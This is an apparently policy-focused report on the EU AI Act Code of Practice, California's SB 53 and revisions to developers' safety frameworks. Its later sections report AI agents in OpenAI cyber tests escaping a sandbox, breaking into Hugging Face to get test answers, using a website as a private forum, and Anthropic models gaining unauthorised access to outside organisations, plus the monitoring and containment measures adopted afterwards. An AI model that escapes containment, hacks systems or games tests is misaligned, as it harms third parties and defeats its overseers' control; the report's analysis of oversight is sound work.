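| Freedom for outside evaluators to publish, normally within 30 business days | All scored 0% |

The Code adds least on release decisions, for which companies already had written procedures. Its largest additions concern independent scrutiny, from inside or outside the company. Those rules would also be the most inconvenient for a developer trying to move quickly.

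SaferAI rated documents rather than conduct, so a company that ignored a detailed framework would still score well. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, although two assessments that also consider matters such as safety research rank Google higher. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and deciding whether a passage deserves a score of 25% or 50% is partly a matter of opinion. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

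SaferAI's ratings do not show that signing the Code improved any company's framework. The seven signatories among the 12 companies rated, counting xAI, averaged 21%, and the five non-signatories averaged 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, since the other five signatories also averaged 16%. The frameworks SaferAI assessed for Anthropic and OpenAI date from spring 2025, before the Code was final, though drafts were already public.

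The scores are most useful as a baseline. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and other developers have had another year to revise theirs. If signatories have since appointed independent risk executives and set up internal audits, but comparable non-signatories have not, the Code is a likely reason.

### What companies have tied to the Code

OpenAI, which decided to sign the Code in July 2025, has been the most explicit about the connection between the Code and its existing practices. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* describes signing as reinforcing measures that the company says it had pioneered over several years.

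OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on advanced models. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU's rules.

The new document is almost certainly a result of the two laws, since its purpose is to explain compliance with them. It is harder to tell whether conduct changed. OpenAI states that its older Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing severe risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of that framework. A company could write such a document without testing any model differently. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its main safety policy.

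The risks a company chooses to cover would be a better indicator of the Code's effect than what the company says about itself. SaferAI found that Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of the 12 to cover manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which is one route to loss of control. That version dates from September 2025, two months after the Code made it compulsory for signatories to assess manipulation. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the addition, but Google may have planned it for its own reasons. The evidence for the Code's influence will be stronger if other signatories start to test for manipulation and non-signatories do not.

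Much of the relevant evidence is confidential. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and model reports, so it can see whether a developer added a test or postponed a release. Researchers see only the summaries that companies publish.

### Training data, where the duty is public

Model providers must publish a summary of their training data, and outsiders can easily check whether they have done so. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, whether or not the provider has signed the Code, and the Commission supplies a template for the summary.

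By March 2026, some of the largest developers had not published the training data summaries that the Act requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had instead added a paragraph or two about training data to other documents. The researchers assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but the one for Microsoft's Phi model did not.

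Large developers have more to lose than small teams from publishing summaries, because a detailed summary could help copyright holders sue them and competitors copy them. New York employers with poor audit results have a similar reason not to publish. Cost probably doesn't explain the missing summaries, since small teams with far less money had managed to write them.

Timing is another possible explanation. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, but the large developers had released new ones since August 2025. The duty already applied to these new models, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of this delay in enforcement. The researchers campaign for more openness about training data, and the Mozilla Foundation, where Gahntz works, supported their research, but anyone can check whether a summary is online.

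The episode suggests that signing the Code is a poor guide to how a company treats its other duties under the Act. OpenAI and Google had signed all three chapters but had not published the summaries that the Act required. If the large developers' summaries appeared soon after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, enforcement would be the most likely reason.

### Staying below the threshold or out of the EU

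A developer that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs could avoid the systemic-risk duties by stopping at 0.9 × 10^25, and would lose little capability. The leading developers could not do this, because their best models need far more computing than the threshold. Mid-sized companies whose next model would only just cross the threshold have the strongest incentive to stay below it.

If developers were avoiding the threshold, an unusual number of models would fall just below 10^25 FLOPs. Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as a model's size, and a typical estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25. A company may also stop a training run below the threshold because it has run out of money or the model has stopped improving. Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model stays out of the tier,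 because the Commission can still include a model trained with less compute.

The Code has its own threshold, which lets a developer skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests and have no other feature that materially raises the risk. The reference model must have been on sale before the Code came out or have gone through the full process. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the work by improving its models in many small steps and comparing each only with the last.

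Developers can also release a model later in Europe or not at all, and some did so before the model rules applied. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had raised questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models, which could process images and text, from the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute was over the use of Europeans' data for training. These cases show that developers will keep products out of the EU for a time when they dislike its rules, although the rules in question were mostly about privacy.

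A researcher could test whether the AI Act caused a later delay by comparing a model's release dates in the EU and Britain. Britain has a similar data protection law but no equivalent of the AI Act, so a release there months before the EU would suggest that the AI Act or another EU law, such as the Digital Markets Act, caused the delay. The comparison is imperfect because British and EU regulators can interpret similar privacy rules differently.

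A delay leaves European users and businesses with an older model, but it can also be what the Code is meant to produce. If a developer finds a model's biological risk unacceptable and delays its release everywhere for two months to add safeguards, the process has worked. A delay only in the EU would still expose people elsewhere to the risk, and Europeans too if that risk is a pandemic.

### Whether the Code holds practice in place

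The drafters based the Code on what companies already did, so critics can object that it makes the practices of 2025 the standard for later years. Companies might stop improving their practices once they meet that standard, even as their models become more dangerous. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from a European think tank, describes the dilemma that overly specific rules soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means.

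The drafters' solution was to refer to standards that change over time. Model evaluations, for example, must be at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, beyond "best practice", meaning what developers themselves accept as best. A method of testing for biological risk that was adequate in 2025 could therefore fall short in 2027 even if the Code's text stays the same.

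The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles who decides what counts as the state of the art as it changes. It proposes that any expert should be able to submit a better method to the AI Office, with evidence such as peer review or independent reproduction, and that the office should keep a register of the methods it accepts. Without such a procedure, developers largely decide for themselves what is current, and the standard may advance only as fast as they want.

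Safeguards could also weaken. SaferAI found clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks that let the companies consider what competitors do when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate. Anthropic reasoned that its model would add little risk if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one without safeguards. If several developers reason this way, each can cite the others to justify doing less.

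Supporters can reply that a fixed minimum is better than a promise the company can withdraw. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually contains them. Under the Code, a signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026, including by demanding information, gaining access to models and recalling them.

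This reply is stronger where the signatory has made a precise promise. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission has to show a breach of the Act, and a precise promise makes that easier. A developer that reports a stolen model after three weeks has clearly missed a five-day deadline. But if the developer releases the biology model after setting its own tiers, choosing its own safety margin and concluding that the risk is acceptable, the Commission would have to argue that the company's judgement was wrong.

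## California's frontier AI law and the split between legal and voluntary safety policies

Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California can fine a large developer simply for breaking its own published safety framework, which the EU cannot do under its Code of Practice. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and it gives developers a reason to think carefully about what they promise in their frameworks. Anthropic wrote a new framework to comply with the law and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. In February 2026 it dropped the older policy's unconditional promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

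### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs, including any later fine-tuning. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large" frontier developers and have more duties. The table follows the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

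| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
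| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about following the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency rules | None set | Up to $1 million per violation |

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In the framework, the developer must explain its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection against theft and internal governance.

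The law requires developers to address these subjects but lets them decide most of the content. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model that reaches a certain level of skill in biology. If it releases such a model without that testing, the state's Attorney General can sue. If it had promised only to consider outside testing, the same release would probably be lawful. The developer can also weaken the promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

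Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but a product engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no law has less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

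Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue, while the EU could fine the same company at least fifteen times as much. Violations may also go undetected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

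New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, the main differences are that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models.

### Anthropic's legal framework

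On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage by the AI and loss of control over it. It also covers protection against theft and incident response.

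Anthropic was already doing much of this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. In its announcement, the company said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keep the older policy as a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice. It also argued that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition grew.

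### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic changed its voluntary policy nine weeks later. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that under this commitment Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

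Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation if other developers do not.

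Anthropic (2026) explained that it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that a careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development.

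The old promise may also have distorted the tests. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The article concludes that companies cannot be expected to hold to safety rules that they themselves write and judge.

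Still, by Anthropic's account, the old voluntary policy had changed what the company did. To meet its own requirements, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Replacing the policy with a weaker one could therefore also change what the company does.

### Which promises the state can enforce

The next table shows how SB 53 applies to the main commitments in the two documents. The voluntary commitments come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

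| Commitment | Document | Enforceable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess models against tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Compliance Framework | Yes |
| Publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Compliance Framework | Yes |
| Maintain or improve current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Scaling policy | Only if the Compliance Framework contains it too |
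| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Scaling policy | No, but a false statement in one could break the law |
| Work towards published safety goals | Scaling policy | No; Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments |
| Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have stronger safeguards | Scaling policy | No |
| Meet the industry-wide recommendations | Scaling policy | No; Anthropic makes no unconditional commitment |

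Anthropic writes that its voluntary policy may also serve some regulatory requirements, so the legal and voluntary policies are not entirely separate. But it also says that the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, rather than as SB 53 defines it, and that it addresses the law's definition elsewhere. This difference in definitions makes it harder to argue that the whole policy is part of the framework the law requires.

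A company can also make a voluntary promise binding by moving it into the legal document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic had moved its commitments to security audits from its scaling policy to its Compliance Framework. Someone reading only the scaling policy would think Anthropic had dropped the commitments, although the state can now enforce them.

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened four and added 26 new ones. Its long public explanation omitted 27 of these 86 changes and mentioned another 31 only in general terms. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Even if SB 53 had applied to the policy, it would not have required a fuller account, because a developer has to explain why its framework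 changed but not list each change.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the scaling policy four more times by July, with mixed effects. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, to request an external review of a Risk Report and by requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

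Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy reduced scrutiny by requiring the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. But it also increased scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to tell the public when it has redacted something. The revision also clarified that the policy's threshold for automated research is met only if AI progress speeds up dramatically, not if AI tools keep progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

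The Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Zhu. Anthropic publishes a changelog but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. Anthropic keeps old versions of the voluntary policy online, so the public can check changes to the voluntary promises more easily than changes to the binding ones.

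The framework seems to have expanded to cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic's December announcement did not list this risk, but the company's *Voluntary Commitments* page, written after version 3.0, does. The EU's Code requires developers to assess manipulation and SB 53 does not, so the Code is the more likely reason if Anthropic did add it later.

### What the other developers published

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a compliance document separate from its main safety policy, which it last updated in April 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revised their main frameworks in 2026. Zhu's counts show that the revisions differed greatly:

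| Revision completed in 2026 | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The counts give every commitment equal weight, so a promise to pause development counts the same as a promise about paperwork. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first coding and the reliability checks, and no second person independently coded the changes. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened, but less well on whether the company had announced the change.

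Meta had the most to add to its safety framework. Just before SB 53 took effect, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but SB 53 also requires large developers to manage the risk of a model evading control. Meta has since more than doubled its list of commitments and, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), renamed the document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. SB 53 may have prompted part of this expansion, but so could the EU's rules or Meta's own plans.

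According to METR, xAI's framework set out numerical thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". That wording would be hard to enforce, because the company could choose not to use the thresholds or procedures without breaking a promise.

xAI's June revision raises a more direct legal question. Zhu found no public explanation of it, although 34 of the 48 earlier commitments had changed. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material modification, so xAI may have broken the law. Zhu does not accuse it of doing so. The law does not define "material modification", and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu counted changes to individual commitments.

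### A lawsuit under older laws

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested such models under strict control but missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and the state cites this as evidence of poor monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

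The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the law's narrow scope a mistake in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a San Francisco news report. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the law's high thresholds. A break-in that injures nobody could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

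If the lawsuit leads a court to find that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, companies will have reason to fear that older consumer law also applies to voluntary statements. Keeping a promise out of the SB 53 framework would then give them less legal protection than it seems to.

### Whether legal duties displace voluntary ones

Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that a legal minimum protects safety promises from competition. A developer that tests its models carefully moves more slowly than one that doesn't, and a common rule reduces this disadvantage. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would require all covered developers to follow practices that Anthropic and several others had already adopted. Meta's longer framework fits this argument. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) went further and proposed that developers answer to a government agency with the power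 to act on their test results.

The protection is limited, however, because each developer largely writes its own minimum standards. If competition intensifies, a company can lower its binding commitments by publishing a weaker framework and a justification. The law does prohibit a company from ignoring its current framework or lying about it. The CSIS think-tank report *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills failed.

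The opposite interpretation is that companies retreat to the legal minimum and loosen voluntary promises that went further. SB 53 could encourage this because a company that violates its framework can face a fine and a public lawsuit, which gives its lawyers reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework. A company that can point to its legal compliance may also lose less trust when it weakens its voluntary policy. The timing of Anthropic's change fits this interpretation.

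Fear of fines does not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because the promise was in a voluntary document and could have stayed there without becoming a duty under SB 53. Anthropic did not say it dropped the promise because the law had made it unnecessary, although a company would be unlikely to give that reason publicly.

Companies also began loosening their policies before the law. In October 2024, three months before legislators introduced SB 53, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 commitments in its policy and strengthened ten. Across the seven developers whose revisions Zhu traced, 78% of changes to existing commitments were in the weaker direction before 2026 and 72% afterwards. Without Anthropic, the share fell from 75% to 60%. This fall is not evidence that SB 53 helped, because different companies revised their policies in the two periods. But if the law had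 caused a general retreat, the share should have risen.

Competition is therefore the more likely main cause of Anthropic's change. There is little evidence that the law caused the change, though it did not prevent it.

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings would be a complete set of Compliance Framework versions. These would show whether Anthropic kept its legal commitments steady while loosening the voluntary ones, in which case the legal minimum did protect something, or weakened both together, in which case it protected little. The EU's AI Office could make this comparison for developers that signed the Code's safety chapter, because they must send the office every update.

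Researchers could also compare developers above and below SB 53's thresholds. If companies in both groups weaken their voluntary promises equally fast, the law is probably not the reason. The groups would need to be otherwise similar, which is hard to achieve because the law covers the richest companies with the largest models.

Another test is to trace each promise that disappeared from a voluntary policy. A promise that moved into the legal framework, as Anthropic's security audits did, became stronger. If a company dropped a promise altogether, internal records showing that lawyers advised this because of SB 53 would be direct evidence of displacement. Such records are normally confidential, but a lawsuit or a whistleblower could reveal them.

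## The first EU enforcement test, after AI agents broke into outside systems

California sued OpenAI under older state laws over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission is examining that attack and intrusions by Anthropic's models under the AI Act, and may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. Its case depends partly on whether the Act covers tests that a developer runs internally. Both companies have meanwhile tightened their safety arrangements, but the incidents explain most of these changes better than EU pressure does.

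### What happened during the tests

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and one that was still unreleased.

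Anthropic then looked for similar cases. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article, reports that on 23 July the company suspended its cyber tests and began reviewing 141,006 past runs. It found six problematic runs, about one in 23,500. Problems this rare are easy to miss unless somebody checks every run. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the incidents resulted in unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

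Two more OpenAI incidents had become public by September. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, according to independent security researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

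### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating, starting with demands for documents and information. Stan notes that a company can be fined solely for refusing to answer a demand.

The first formal demands went out in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed them to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the recipients. She said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

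- how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model,
- how much access they give to outside evaluators,
- what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

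In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an inquiry. Constantin reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. That month, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

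The latest report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), cites a Bloomberg article of 4 December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December but might slip to January. They also said the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether any EU organisation was among the victims. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the two companies' replies. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

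According to Stanciuc, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. But Virkkunen's October description resembles the August questions, so the two companies may have been among the first recipients.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 34 staff in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected its first three to six months of enforcement to influence enforcement for years.

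Political pressure comes from both sides. After the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for more than the Act requires, as reported in Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

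Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests.

A laboratory test does not obviously become a real-world test when an AI agent escapes onto the internet. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, suggests that the purpose of a test matters as well as its location. A hospital trial may count as real-world testing if the software does its clinical job there, but purely technical checks in the same hospital may still count as development. By that reasoning, OpenAI's test was still laboratory research, because the company intended to keep it in a sandbox.

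The opposite reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be challenging how the companies prepared for a dangerous test rather than their decision to run one.

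The wording of Article 55 gives this reading some support, since the mention of development would add little if nothing before release counted. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can also arise during training. But a defence lawyer could reply that some risks from development appear only after release, such as a hidden flaw that enters a model during training but may do no harm until customers use it. Article 55 could cover such risks without covering the tests themselves.

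The Commission has a narrower argument against OpenAI that avoids much of this dispute. Sol was already on the market as the company's flagship model, so testing it was not pre-release testing. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a special version without the usual filters, but the Commission counts versions from the same large training run as one model. The exemption fits the unreleased model better.

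The table shows what each reading would mean for a developer that wants to test an unreleased model's hacking skills.

| Question | The exemption covers the test | The risk duties cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer assess the risk of an escape first? | Not under the AI Act | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine it for a weak sandbox? | No | Yes, if the developer failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
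| Can it run the test without the usual filters? | Yes | Yes, if other safeguards make up for them |
| Do laws against hacking and rules on compensation still apply? | Yes | Yes |

If the exemption covers such tests, the Act will have the least influence where models are most capable and have the fewest safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, which will often be more capable than anything on sale. A developer could describe much of this internal use as research. That argument would be weaker for an unreleased model that staff use every day to write the company's software, but the boundary between research and ordinary use is unclear.

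The broader reading could discourage useful tests. Developers sometimes have to turn off safeguards to test as thoroughly as the Code of Practice requires. A company that fears a fine after every accident may choose easier tests and learn less about its model. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem with reporting duties. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to make them less thorough. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

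A sensible version of the broader reading would require developers to run dangerous tests in secure conditions, without penalising them for what the tests reveal. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents. But only the EU's courts can settle what the exemption means, and they have not ruled on it.

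### Which incidents the companies had to report

The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office is separate. The definition of a serious incident quoted in DLA Piper (2025) depends on the incident's consequences. The Commission has published a reporting template, and it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

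OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. Arnold and Llerena doubt that any US state law, including California's SB 53, required OpenAI to report the attack. The report to the AI Office is therefore one of the clearest signs that EU law affected what a company did, although OpenAI might have informed the office anyway.

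A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI did not file a report on RubyGems. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that OpenAI had reported the incident involving the German-language website, but ten days later Euractiv wrote that it had not. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because its reporters were in direct contact with the Commission. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

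A narrow interpretation could be correct. Hennis points out that when agents filled a dormant website with messages, nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. But the Code also requires its signatories to use information about "near misses", which the Act does not mention. If near misses suggest that a developer's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its whole safety framework. OpenAI signed the Code, so it may have had to learn from the incident even if it did not have to report it.

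### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down its most advanced training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused some of this work and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised more secure research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

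OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The new precautions had therefore not fully solved the problem, though this time the company stopped training and evaluating these models.

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on similar documents. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

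By November OpenAI had turned some of these ideas into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for three stages:

- Research: frontier training runs without live internet access, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.
- Internal use: the company tests a model's behaviour before staff use it and then monitors it closely.
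- Release: further safeguards address misuse by customers and harmful behaviour by the model itself.

A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. This resembles the approval that many companies already require before release, but it starts earlier. If OpenAI follows the rules, an unreleased model will receive scrutiny that the AI Act may not require.

These descriptions come from OpenAI, so on their own they are evidence only of what it has promised. The pauses are stronger evidence that its conduct changed, because they delayed work it wanted to do, but outsiders would need internal records to judge how much work stopped.

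### Outside assessors

The two companies also gave outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

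OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company agreed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on a set of questions for each to work on. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors can see things that a test of a finished model misses, such as whether staff ignored a warning or whether a sandbox was secure. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor might have asked beforehand what would happen if the models got out. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they examine, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

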